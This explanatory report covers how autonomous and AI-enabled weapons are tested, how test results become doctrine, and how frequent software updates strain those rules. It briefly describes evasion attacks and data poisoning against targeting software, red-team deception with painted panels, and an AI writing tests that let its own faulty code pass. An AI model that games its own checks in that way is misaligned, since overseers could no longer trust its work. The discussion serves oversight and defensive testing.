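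Simulation is more dependable when testers use it to look for failures. They can safely explore dangerous or unusual situations, such as a munition losing its link while an airliner crosses its path, and then recreate the most worrying ones in live trials. If the real weapon also fails, they have found a real fault, even if the simulator is poor in other respects. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, similarly says that digital models "must be coupled with live data collection" that validates and updates them.

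GAO has urged the Pentagon to test in repeated rounds and make more use of digital twins, which are virtual copies of a system that engineers update with data from the real one. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations on test policy, partly agreed with five, and rejected one. Eight months later, the Pentagon had not addressed any of them, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

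### Enemies who adapt after the test

A failure rate measured in trials predicts performance in combat only if the weapon meets similar situations there. An enemy can look for the situations in which the weapon does worst and create more of them. A recognition program might make one mistake in 1,000 ordinary scenes and still fail every time a certain pattern is painted on a roof. An enemy who discovers the pattern can paint it on more roofs, and the rate of 1 in 1,000 would no longer predict how often the program fails in combat.

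The 2024 manual requires live-fire testers to include attacks on the AI itself. In an evasion attack, someone alters the sensor's input so that the software misinterprets it. Data poisoning happens earlier, when someone slips misleading examples into the data developers use to train or check a model. The requirement is useful, but a red team, the group that plays the enemy, can prove only that a weakness exists. If it finds none, an enemy with more money and time might still succeed.

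Red teams could make their results more useful to doctrine writers by recording how much effort each successful attack took. A deception that requires a captured munition and six months of laboratory work justifies different precautions from one that two people can carry out with paint in an afternoon. Some trials should give the red team a complete munition to take apart, since the enemy may recover any that crashes without exploding.

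The speed of correction also matters. If engineers take three weeks to fix a weakness that the enemy discovers on the first day, commanders need a way to fight without the weapon in the meantime. The directive's reprogramming requirement gives testers a reason to measure the time from discovering a weakness to delivering the correction, including any retesting the new software needs.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

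Test results are more credible when someone independent of the programme checks them. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) does this for the Pentagon. Congress created the office in 1983, after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed in tests. The armed forces run their own trials, while DOT&E sets policy, reviews the plans for major programmes and reports on the results. Under Directive 3000.09, it also sets standards for testing autonomous weapons after a change and for collecting data on them in service.

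On 27 May 2025, less than six months after DOT&E issued the manual on testing AI, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require and that made it harder to deploy good weapons quickly. The order also ended contractor support within seven days. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025).

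Hegseth gave a broader justification that November, telling an audience at the National War College, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The argument has some force, because troops also run a risk while they wait for a weapon that would help them. But they can manage the extra risk only if they know what the weapon does badly, and doctrine writers can set limits on use only for faults that someone has documented.

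GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) is the main independent study of what happened next. The remaining staff told auditors they had taken on more programmes, sometimes in fields they didn't know well. They also said weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. The end of a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, and a shortage of secure offices made it harder to oversee classified programmes. GAO also found that some processes had become more streamlined.

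Counts of the original staff differ. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled. GAO's breakdown by division adds up to only 89 posts before the order, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The recovery has been uneven. By January the cyber division had nine of its original ten posts, but air warfare had only six of 14, and land and expeditionary warfare had five of 19. The last two divisions would presumably oversee many of the new uncrewed aircraft and ground vehicles. GAO also heard of gaps in expertise on electronic warfare, which testers need to judge how a weapon performs under jamming.

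The number of programmes under DOT&E's oversight fell from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for the previous four years. Some of the drop came from programmes finishing testing, merging or being cancelled, rather than from the staff cut. In February 2026 the oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the "middle tier" route, which skips some of the usual steps to deliver weapons faster. Staff feared that the armed forces could use such routes to avoid operational and live-fire tests. Directive 3000.09 requires testing on those routes too, but DOT&E would not be checking most of it because so few of the programmes are on its list.

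Nobody has publicly measured how the staff cuts at DOT&E affected the weapons. GAO identified a risk, relying heavily on interviews with DOT&E staff, but did not confirm any case in which a faulty weapon reached troops because of the cuts. This is only mildly reassuring, because the audit ended about a year after the order and DOT&E, the office best placed to document such a case, lost most of its staff.

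The public has also lost access to much of the evidence. On 30 July 2026, DOT&E's director, Amy Henninger, restricted 25 years of unclassified annual reports to holders of a military access card, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details into profiles of American weaknesses. The concern is plausible, particularly for weapons that an enemy could defeat with a simple trick. But removing reports that had been public for years offers less protection, because a foreign intelligence service could already have copied them.

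Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded that the Pentagon restore the reports and reverse the staff cuts. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) notes that the law requires the office to publish the annual reports it sends to Congress. American doctrine writers with an access card can still read the reports, but allied officers without a card and outside researchers can't, so fewer people can challenge a doctrine publication that overstates a weapon's test results.

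### Turning test results into limits of use

Under Directive 3000.09, doctrine must help commanders and operators understand the limits of a weapon's autonomy in realistic conditions. Combatant commanders must also use weapons in ways consistent with their testing. The simplest way for doctrine writers to meet both requirements is to state the tested conditions as limits of use. The table gives an example for a hypothetical loitering munition that attacks armoured vehicles.

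| Test result | Statement in doctrine |
|---|---|
| Over open farmland by day, no attacks on civilian vehicles in 3,000 varied encounters | Units may use autonomous mode here. The tested error rate is below 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles |
| Over the same farmland at night, no attacks on civilian vehicles in 60 encounters | A person approves each attack. The error rate could be nearly 5% |
| In snow, three attacks on civilian vehicles in 12 encounters | Units do not use the munition in snow |
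| In towns, no trials | Performance is unknown. Units do not use the munition in towns |
| A red team deceived the software with painted panels after two days' work | Units assume that the enemy can do the same, and confirm targets with a different kind of sensor |

Doctrine should distinguish conditions in which the weapon failed from those in which nobody tested it, even when the immediate instruction for both is not to use it. If the weapon was never tested in towns, more trials might be enough to permit its use there, but if it failed in snow, the weapon itself has to be improved. In an emergency, a commander might also risk using the weapon in an untested condition, though using it where it is known to fail would be reckless. Doctrine should specify who may make that decision.

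Limits are useful only if a unit can check them. Two officers told to use the munition "in good visibility" may disagree about what counts as good, but they can measure whether visibility exceeds three kilometres. The weapon may also cross a limit during its mission. If it was tested only in daylight, a two-hour search should start at least two hours before dark.

Writers also have to decide how far to generalise between tested conditions. A munition that works at 10 and 30 degrees Celsius will probably work at 20, because engineers understand how heat affects batteries and motors. Writers have much less reason to expect software that works in farmland and desert to work in a suburb, because a suburb is not an intermediate condition between the two. Where a claim depends on an older weapon's record, the publication should name that weapon and give the estimate without its record, so that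 readers can see how much of the confidence came from trials of the weapon they will use. Operators' exercises may later justify wider limits, and the publication should list the software version tested for each limit.

Test findings do not automatically shape doctrine, as the neglected findings on Patriot showed. A force could prevent such neglect by requiring its doctrine command to answer every test finding in writing before the weapon enters service, either with a limit on the weapon's use or with a reason for not setting one.

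## What do experimental units and early combat use add?

Formal tests measure how a weapon performs in set conditions, but they leave many practical questions open, such as how many people it takes to launch one from a bare airfield and how much of a fighter pilot's attention it uses. To answer these questions for the CCA, the US Air Force gave the aircraft to a unit that works out tactics while engineers are still developing it.

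### The Experimental Operations Unit

The Experimental Operations Unit (EOU) began in 2023 as a detachment of the Air Force's 53rd Wing. It became a squadron-equivalent unit on 5 June 2025, at Nellis Air Force Base, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *'Kill More, Die Less'* (2025). Its commander, Matthew Jensen, told the AFA panel in February 2026 that he had started it with one colleague. Jensen had flown remotely piloted aircraft, his colleague had flown the F-35, and both had been weapons school instructors. He said the unit's mission was to "discover" how best to use the aircraft, and that its tactics so far were mostly "whiteboard ideas".

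A US military aircraft normally goes through research, prototyping, developmental testing and operational testing in that order, and Jensen says it usually takes 10 to 15 years to reach the troops. He wants to cut that to two or three years, so his people work beside the manufacturers during the early flights, learning the aircraft and trying out ideas while engineers check that it flies properly.

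The debrief is the clearest public example of the unit changing something. After early demonstrations, software engineers searched the code to find out why an aircraft had done what it did. Pilots instead ask a wingman why, and keep asking until they know whether the mistake was in perceiving, deciding or acting. The unit concluded that reading code would not work in a pilots' debrief, and began developing an alternative with MIT Lincoln Laboratory and others.

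Brigadier General David Epperson, who commands the Air Force Warfare Center, warned the panel against treating the CCA as "just another fighter". People had first pictured an ordinary formation of one crewed aircraft and three CCAs. He expects control to pass more fluidly between crewed aircraft, and Jensen thinks dozens of people might deal with one CCA in a day. If they are right, rules borrowed from fighter formations won't adequately cover handovers.

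Suppose a draft procedure requires a fighter pilot to approve every change of course by two CCAs. In ten practice runs, the pilot keeps up with the requests in only four. The unit could change the tactic so that the pilot approves a whole route in advance, or ask the manufacturer for software that sends fewer requests. It then flies ten more runs. If it makes both changes at once, it won't know which one helped.

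Suppose the pilot now keeps up in seven runs out of ten, up from four. This is weak evidence that the change helped. If the change did nothing and the 11 good runs fell at random between the two sets, the second set would still get seven or more of them about 18 per cent of the time. The pilot has also had practice, which could explain some of the improvement. A fresh pilot, more runs and a few scenarios that nobody has seen before would make the comparison fairer. The new scenarios matter because crews can refine a tactic until it works in only one scenario.

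### Edwards, April 2026

Between 5 and 12 April 2026, airmen from the unit flew a CCA prototype, Anduril's YFQ-44A, at Edwards Air Force Base in California. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force's Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA*, the dates come from Anduril because the Air Force did not give them. The airmen worked from a simulated forward base that lacked the facilities of a large base. They used a ruggedised laptop to load mission plans, start the automatic taxi and take-off, and send new orders in flight. They also loaded and unloaded weapons and did the preflight and postflight checks.

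Jensen said in the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* that every sortie had "a warfighter, not an engineer or test pilot" controlling the aircraft. It is less clear who maintained the aircraft. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril's YFQ-44A Completes First Experimental Testing with Air Force Operators* reports that Anduril's staff handed operations over entirely, but a photograph in the U.S. Air Force's *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise* (2026) shows airmen and Anduril technicians maintaining an aircraft together. Anduril also says maintenance took only "a handful" of maintainers with a few days' training. Planners would need to know how much the technicians helped before they could safely staff a squadron on that basis.

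The Air Force said the flights had refined its procedures for deploying and supporting the aircraft. It did not say which procedures had changed, how many sorties the unit flew or what went wrong. Public accounts describe operators on the ground with a laptop, so the exercise offers little evidence about directing a CCA from a fighter cockpit.

The other prototype, General Atomics' YFQ-42A, missed the exercise. It crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* adds that the autopilot was a new design. The company changed the software, and flights resumed on 21 May.

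According to Breaking Defense, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the programme, said the response to the crash "validates our approach to accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". The fault did less harm over California than it would have in a war. But the crash supports testing more than it supports an experimental unit, because it happened during flight testing, which every new aircraft goes through.

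### A missile fired at a digital target

On 15 July the Air Force announced that a YFQ-44A had fired an AIM-120 AMRAAM missile over the Mojave Desert. The target was virtual. An Air Force spokesperson said the missile was inert, according to *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026). The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* attributes the shot to a test force of military staff, civil servants and contractors from the 412th Test Wing, and does not mention the EOU.

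Before the shot, the testers flew the aircraft with inert missiles attached to see how it handled, and then checked in a simulated environment that it carried out operators' commands precisely. The shot let them compare their computer models with data from a real launch. Because there was no target aircraft, it could not show whether a CCA would find and correctly identify an enemy.

The official descriptions leave some doubt about who controlled the shot. The Air Force says that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". In the same announcement, General Dale White, who oversees the programme for the Pentagon, says that a CCA can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The statements agree if a person approves each shot and the aircraft then performs the remaining steps, but they conflict if a pilot can set the parameters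 and leave the aircraft to fire when something meets them. The Air Force did not say where the operator was, what the operator could see or how long the decision took, and a doctrine writer would need those details to tell the two arrangements apart.

General Atomics' aircraft also fired an AIM-120 at a digital target in November, but from an internal weapons bay, according to Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026).

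### Creech and the autumn trials

The EOU took both types of aircraft to Creech Air Force Base in Nevada from 20 to 24 July. It practised Agile Combat Employment, the Air Force's plan to spread aircraft over many small bases so that an enemy can't destroy them all at once. In TWZ's *Fury Loyal Wingman Arrives At Creech AFB For Agile Combat Deployment Trials* (2026), a spokesperson said that military operators were running ground and flight operations from end to end, with Dutch observers present. Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026) reports that crews serviced, refuelled and relaunched the aircraft and loaded inert missiles.

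Anduril adds, in Air Data News' *US Air Force tests how small teams will operate*, that airmen gave the YFQ-44A its tasks from several locations during a mission and, for the first time, directly supervised its daily autonomous missions. The change suggests that the airmen at Edwards, though already controlling every sortie, had either set the aircraft simpler tasks or left more of the supervision to the company.

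Officers from the Air Force's independent operational test agency observed the exercise at Creech and can use data from such exercises to inform fielding decisions, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft at Creech*. This involves independent testers much earlier than usual. However, the unit designed the exercise for its own purposes, and an operator who wants to learn how to refuel quickly may have no reason to create the conditions in which the aircraft is most likely to fail.

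The Air Force said that the exercise had demonstrated "reliability and extended range" but published no figures for either. It also did not name the crewed fighters that flew with the CCAs, according to AIN's *U.S. Air Force Extends Collaborative Combat Aircraft Trials*. It had not settled how to support the aircraft over the long term. In October the general in charge of Air Force Materiel Command said, "we're just starting to develop the sustainment framework for the CCAs", as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Air Force just starting CCA drone sustainment planning*. A five-day exercise can show that a small crew can turn an aircraft round, but it is too short to show how many spare engines a squadron needs for a year.

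Crewed fighters played a larger part in the autumn. In October, an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A broad instructions, which its software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks, according to Stassis (2026) in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*. The Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres or tasks, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*. In November, several CCAs flew in formation for the first time and practised tactics for fighting aircraft beyond visual range, according to Stassis (2026) in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*.

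By 3 December two aircraft of each type had flown about 1,785 miles from Creech to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first exercise with a large force (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*). Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, the EOU's director of operations, had said in September that the exercise would be the first live attempt at the whole sequence of a CCA attack. He listed basic questions, such as whether the radio works and whether the button for marking a target does what it should. The unit had worked on tactics for three years but was only beginning to learn how CCAs behave in a large formation.

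### Compared with waiting for a finished aircraft

Early experiments give operators a say while changes are still easy to make. The people who write tactics also learn the aircraft's faults first-hand and can allow for them, which Patriot's tactics did not do for that system's faults. Squadrons should then have at least draft tactics to work from when production aircraft arrive.

The Air Force awarded production contracts to both manufacturers in June 2026, before the missile shot and the Creech exercise, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force reaches CCA milestone with live-firing of missile* (2026). Crews can still change tactics, and companies can change software, but if the aircraft turned out to need more fuel or a different weapons bay, the change would now be expensive. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon*, White said the unit's data would also shape the next batch of CCAs,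 where findings about hardware may have the most effect.

Tactics developed on prototypes may also not suit the machines that enter service. The Air Force plans to choose a main supplier in 2027 for the software that directs the mission, and Jensen says that the competing products are "not equal". The experimental unit draws on some of the Air Force's best tacticians, and the Air Force has not decided who will serve in ordinary squadrons. Even if a weapons school instructor finds a procedure easy, an average crew should try it before it is published.

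White said he hated to call the unit's flying "flight test" and preferred "operator orientation". That description is fair, so the flying can't replace formal testing of whether an aircraft meets its requirements. Helfrich defended speed less carefully, saying that an 85 per cent solution today is "infinitely better" than a complete one "that never arrives". The usual alternative is a better aircraft that arrives later, and whether it is worth the wait depends on what the missing 15 per cent contains. Commanders can plan around a shorter range, but they may not be able to plan around poor target identification.

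### What Ukrainian units learn

No collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) has flown in combat. But Ukrainian units have been revising their tactics for drones and ground robots under fire since 2022, and probably have more experience doing so than anyone except their Russian opponents.

Many of their newer drones have terminal guidance. A pilot flies a small explosive drone using video from its camera and marks a vehicle on the screen. Software then tracks the vehicle in the camera image and steers the drone over the last stretch, even if jamming or a hill cuts the video link. Because the pilot has chosen the target, such a drone is semi-autonomous under the American definition.

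In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that automation of this kind could raise the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80. On those figures, guidance would make a drone roughly four to eight times as effective. A month earlier, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute in London had estimated that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets. If the other 20 to 40 per cent is taken as the starting point, the gain falls to about two to four times. However, a drone can reach its target without hitting it, and neither estimate comes from a controlled comparison. Pilots may well save guided drones for clear weather and good targets.

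Manufacturers' announcements are even weaker evidence. In July 2025, Auterion said it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract. That shows demand for the kits, but not how many drones carrying them hit their targets.

Armed ground robots have a shorter record. In December 2024 Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said it had attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, using only ground robots and drones. In July 2025 the 3rd Assault Brigade said Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and robots, with no Ukrainian infantry present. These are the brigades' own accounts of operations that went well. People controlled the machines remotely, so doctrine writers can learn about coordinating robots from these attacks, but much less about letting robots choose targets.

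Lessons spread by several routes. Crews talk directly to manufacturers and to other crews, and workshops near the front modify drones themselves. Brave1, a government organisation founded in 2023, connects units with defence companies. Under a government points scheme, units submit video of their hits and spend the points they earn on equipment. The videos give officials a central record of which weapons hit which targets. In 2024 Ukraine made its Unmanned Systems Forces a separate branch of the armed forces. Since February 2025, a joint NATO-Ukraine centre in Bydgoszcz, Poland, has studied the war's lessons and turned them into training.

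Most of this activity produces training, local instructions and purchases, which are closer to tactics, techniques and procedures than to operating doctrine. Ukraine has good reason to keep its current methods secret, so outsiders can't tell how much its General Staff has adopted formally. But the creation of a separate branch shows that drone warfare has changed how its forces are organised.

### The Uran-9 in Syria

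Real operations can quickly expose a wrong assumption, as they did with Russia's Uran-9, a tracked robot with a 30-millimetre gun and anti-tank missiles. An operator drives and fires it by radio from a vehicle, and its makers advertised a control range of about three kilometres. Russia tried it in Syria, and in 2018 Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a Russian defence ministry institute, described the results at a conference in St Petersburg.

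Among buildings, operators could control the robot from only 300 to 500 metres away. They lost contact with it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. The gun fired late six times and once did not fire at all. The sights could detect targets only up to about two kilometres away, and the robot could not shoot accurately while moving.

The range mattered most for doctrine because the robot was meant to keep its crew out of danger, and a crew that has to stay within 500 metres may be exposed to the same fire as the infantry it supports. The enemy could also capture the armed vehicle during an hour and a half without contact. Anisimov concluded that such robots would be unable to perform classic combat tasks for another 10 to 15 years.

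Russia nevertheless accepted the Uran-9 into service in 2019, after its developers said they had fixed the faults. No public trial has tested the repairs. The published figures also omit the robot's operating hours, so nobody can calculate a rate from the 19 losses of contact or compare it with a later version's.

### How far does the evidence travel?

Exercises often restrict what the enemy may do. In Millennium Challenge, a large American war game in 2002, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper led the opposing side. He sent orders by motorcycle courier to avoid electronic eavesdropping, then launched a surprise attack that sank 16 simulated American warships. The organisers restored the fleet and limited what he could do next because thousands of people still had other things to practise, but this made the rest of the exercise a poor test of the American plan. Public accounts of Edwards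 and Creech mention no opposing force that was free to choose its own tactics.

Published results also over-represent successes. Suppose a unit tries a new drone tactic 100 times and it works 30 times. If the unit releases video of 80 per cent of its successes and 10 per cent of its failures, the public sees 24 successes and 7 failures, and the tactic appears to work 77 per cent of the time. Ukraine's points scheme could have a similar effect on the official record, because it gives units a strong reason to submit hits and little reason to submit misses. A force could correct for this by counting every launch.

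Even an accurate result depends on where it came from. The table applies this to three lessons from the cases above.

| Lesson | Where it comes from | What may differ elsewhere | What to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few airmen can keep a CCA flying from a bare base | Several days in American deserts, with company technicians nearby at Edwards | Pacific islands have salt air, heavy rain and long supply lines, and an enemy may be firing missiles at them | Several weeks of flying without company help |
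| Terminal guidance gets a drone past jamming near the target | Ukraine, where pilots usually see a vehicle before they mark it | At sea, a drone may fly for hours and lose its link before anyone sees the ship | Whether a pilot can still mark the right ship over a slow or broken link |
| A robot's operator must stay within 500 metres | Syrian towns, with the Uran-9's original radio | Open country may allow a greater distance, and heavy jamming a shorter one | The same radio in the expected terrain, with a jammer switched on |

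The EOU has started to check the lesson about bases. During exercise Valiant Shield in 2026, it tried similar methods in the Pacific with Boeing's MQ-28, including refuelling and rearming on the island of Rota. Because the MQ-28 is a different aircraft, the trial is better evidence about operating from an island than about how well the CCAs will withstand the conditions there.

A failure in easy conditions can be better evidence of how a weapon will perform in combat than a success. The Uran-9 lost its link against opponents with far less jamming equipment than a modern army, and it would probably have done worse against one. A CCA that flies reliably in uncontested airspace over Nevada may or may not do so under attack. A doctrine writer can therefore restrict a weapon's use as soon as it fails in easy conditions, until engineers have fixed the fault, but should wait for harder trials before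 relaxing a rule because an exercise went well.

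## Can doctrine keep pace with software and hardware upgrades?

A test result or a lesson from an exercise applies to the version of the weapon that produced it. If engineers change the weapon every few weeks, its doctrine may soon describe an outdated version, even though the aircraft looks the same to its crews.

The shortest published intervals between upgrades come from Ukraine. According to Fortune (2026), the retired American general David Petraeus said software updates there arrive in less than a week and hardware changes every few weeks. Phachulia (2026) writes in *Innovation Under Fire* that development cycles that would normally take years now take weeks or even days. These are general descriptions, not measurements, and many of the updates probably affect radios or navigation rather than how targets are chosen.

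How long a drone stays useful depends on whether one means a single model or a whole technology. According to an assessment in the trade journal Army Technology, countermeasures can make even the best drone variants redundant within a few weeks. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-run outlet, estimates that a drone technology stays useful for a year or less, citing the shifts from small reconnaissance drones to first-person-view drones and then to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Guidance on a type of drone might therefore hold for about a year, while instructions for one model could be wrong within a month.

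Doctrine changes much more slowly. According to NDTV, the Pentagon's joint targeting doctrine of April 2026 replaced a version from 19 months earlier, September 2024. A Joint Staff spokesperson called the revision a "comprehensive, multi-year process". That is only one broad publication, but the official timetable for revising joint doctrine is 300 days even if nothing goes wrong.

Suppose engineers update a weapon every six weeks and the force revises its manual every two years. Each edition then spans about 17 versions of the software. Seven of those versions appear during the 300-day revision, so the new edition may be out of date when it comes out. At the pace Petraeus describes, one edition would span more than 100 versions.

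Most updates will not affect doctrine. But if each one has a 5 per cent chance of making an instruction in the manual wrong, and the chances are independent, the probability that the manual is still correct after 17 updates is 0.95^17, or about 42 per cent. Readers could not tell from the text which instruction had become wrong.

### What an update can change

A software update can change a weapon as much as a bigger gun changes a tank, but without altering the weapon's appearance.

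An update may add new types of target. Suppose a loitering munition attacks armoured vehicles, and doctrine lets it search open farmland unsupervised because it attacked no civilian vehicles in 3,000 test encounters. Engineers then add truck-mounted missile launchers to its target list. A lorry carrying pipes looks much more like a launcher than like a tank, so the earlier test result no longer justifies letting the munition search unsupervised.

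Engineers may also change the threshold at which a classifier labels an object hostile. Where 2 per cent of objects are hostile, a classifier that correctly labels 95 per cent of hostile objects and 95 per cent of harmless ones will be right about 28 per cent of the objects it labels hostile. If an update raises the share of hostile objects it catches to 98 per cent but makes it wrongly flag 10 per cent of harmless ones, that figure falls to about 17 per cent. Where 90 per cent of objects are hostile, it stays at about 99 per cent. A unit at the front might therefore report that the update works well, while a unit in an area with few hostile objects gets many more false alarms.

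A change in what the weapon does when it loses its link can endanger people who never operate it. If the old version flew home at once and the new one keeps searching for two minutes, an air controller with the old manual might send a helicopter through the search area too soon.

Retraining can also cause new failures in conditions that the old software handled better. Suppose the old software mistook 1 civilian vehicle in 100 for a target, both by day and by night. The retrained version mistakes 1 in 1,000 by day and 3 in 100 by night. If 80 per cent of encounters happen by day, the overall error rate falls from 1 per cent to 0.68 per cent. The engineers can truthfully report an improvement, but crews who work at night will see three times as many mistakes.

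New hardware can have the same effect. A different camera gives the software different pictures, and engineers may have to compress a model to run it on a smaller processor. The Department of Defense's manual for operational testing of AI, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), tells testers to consider the effects of that compression. They also have to watch for drift, in which performance changes without any update because the enemy or the surroundings have changed.

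### The X-62A's software changes

The best-documented case of rapid but controlled change is the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test autonomous flight software. DARPA's air-combat programme made 21 test flights with it between December 2022 and September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software in that time (DefenseScoop, 2024), an average of almost 4,800 lines per flight.

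The aircraft's software is easy to change. Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that engineers can improve an algorithm after a test, reload it and fly again within hours. The Air Force Research Laboratory says engineers switched between two research programmes' algorithms in minutes, so pilots could fly tests for both on the same day.

The team changed the software quickly but increased the danger in steps. According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, the team began with defensive manoeuvres. The X-62A later flew nose to nose against a crewed F-16, with the two aircraft coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

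An operational squadron would find this hard to copy. Each change to the X-62A went to one aircraft, and the people who had written it could study the next flight. A fleet update might reach a hundred aircraft at several bases overnight, and most crews would never meet an engineer. The published accounts also concern flying and contain no evidence about changes to target-recognition software.

The number of lines of code changed is a poor guide to how much an update matters. Engineers can rewrite thousands of lines without changing what the aircraft does, and they can change when a weapon fires by editing a single number.

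### What the present rules require

Under Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense requires appropriate new testing of any change made to a weapon after its initial operational test, to make sure the change has not degraded critical safety features. Testers should use automated tools such as simulation where they can, and they must look for new "operating states".

An operating state is what the weapon is doing at a given moment, such as searching, attacking or returning home. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, can require separate tests of each new or revised state. If engineers change how the weapon moves from one state to another, the whole system may need another operational test.

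These rules suit the lost-link update well, because it changes how the munition moves from searching to returning home. They suit a lower threshold less well, because it may leave the munition's states unchanged and only make it attack more readily. Testers would then have to rely on the general duty to protect critical safety features, and somebody would have to decide that the threshold is such a feature.

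Under the directive, a changed weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those that officials approved, so that the approval no longer covers it. The directive sets no numerical threshold for "substantially". It also requires legal reviews of modifications and "periodic" reviews of doctrine, but sets no interval for the doctrine reviews.

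The Department of Defense's testing manual requires testing to keep pace with the AI model's development and continue after the weapon enters service. Programme managers must set the criteria that will trigger new tests, and test plans must record how often developers retrain a model and how its versions differ. Testers must also support ways to return to an earlier version if the new one causes problems.

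The White House's June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, added a yearly review of Directive 3000.09 and the Pentagon's other policies and guidance on national-security AI. It is unclear whether "guidance" includes doctrine publications. A year is a reasonable interval for rules about who approves weapons, since the previous version of the directive lasted a decade. But a weapon updated every six weeks would go through eight or nine versions between reviews.

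The same memorandum requires the government to ensure that no company can "materially modify" an AI system the armed forces depend on without official knowledge and approval. This should stop a manufacturer from changing a weapon without the Pentagon knowing, but it does not guarantee that the crews will know, because the official who approves the change may work in a procurement office far from them.

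Congress will usually learn that the rules have changed before it learns of a change to a weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, but reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons only once a year, until the end of 2029.

#### The September 2026 software instruction

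Another set of rules covers how developers write software. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed an instruction called "Accelerated Mission Software" on 31 August 2026, and it took effect on 8 September. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that developers must treat AI-generated code as "unverified input". A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical or security-critical functions.

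MeriTalk reports that automated tests written by an AI need the same kind of review as tests written by people. An AI that misunderstands a requirement could write faulty code and then a test that the code passes.

Developers must record the AI models, versions and important datasets they used to generate or test the software. Components of the department must also monitor how AI-enabled systems perform in operation. If doctrine writers receive these records and monitoring results, they could use them to check whether a publication still matches the weapon.

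The instruction also encourages programmes to reuse each other's code. This saves work and can spread a good fix quickly. But a fault in shared code could affect several weapons at once, so two weapons that look like independent sources might make the same mistake.

#### The counter-drone memo

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further to speed up approvals in a memo on counter-drone weapons that he signed on 28 September. According to ExecutiveGov, the armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. If one service has cleared a configuration or a test result, the others must use its documents to speed up their approvals. Officials should issue interim or time-limited approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. The memo does not change the rules for using these weapons in operations.

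It makes sense to stop several services from separately checking the same jammer, but reviewers may not know whether a change creates new risk until they have examined it. They could find out by running a brief automated test on every update, without reopening the whole review.

The memo also changes officials' incentives. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that they must treat delays as operational risks. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a version dated 5 November that requires officials to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work. Commanders still have to weigh the risk of using the weapon. But an official who refuses a request must sign an explanation,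 and the published accounts mention no such requirement for approvals.

Many counter-drone weapons need no senior review under Directive 3000.09, because a person supervises them and they defend against objects. The safety review therefore matters more for them than for a weapon that senior officials also examine.

### Should lawyers review every version?

American lawyers have reviewed new weapons since 1974 to determine whether a force could use them under the law of war. Countries that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must conduct similar reviews, but the protocol does not specify when a modified weapon becomes a new one.

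Repeating the review for every update would waste a lot of time, because some updates, such as a better radio, do not change whether a munition can tell a soldier from a farmer. Retrained recognition software might change this, even if the engineers intended only a small improvement.

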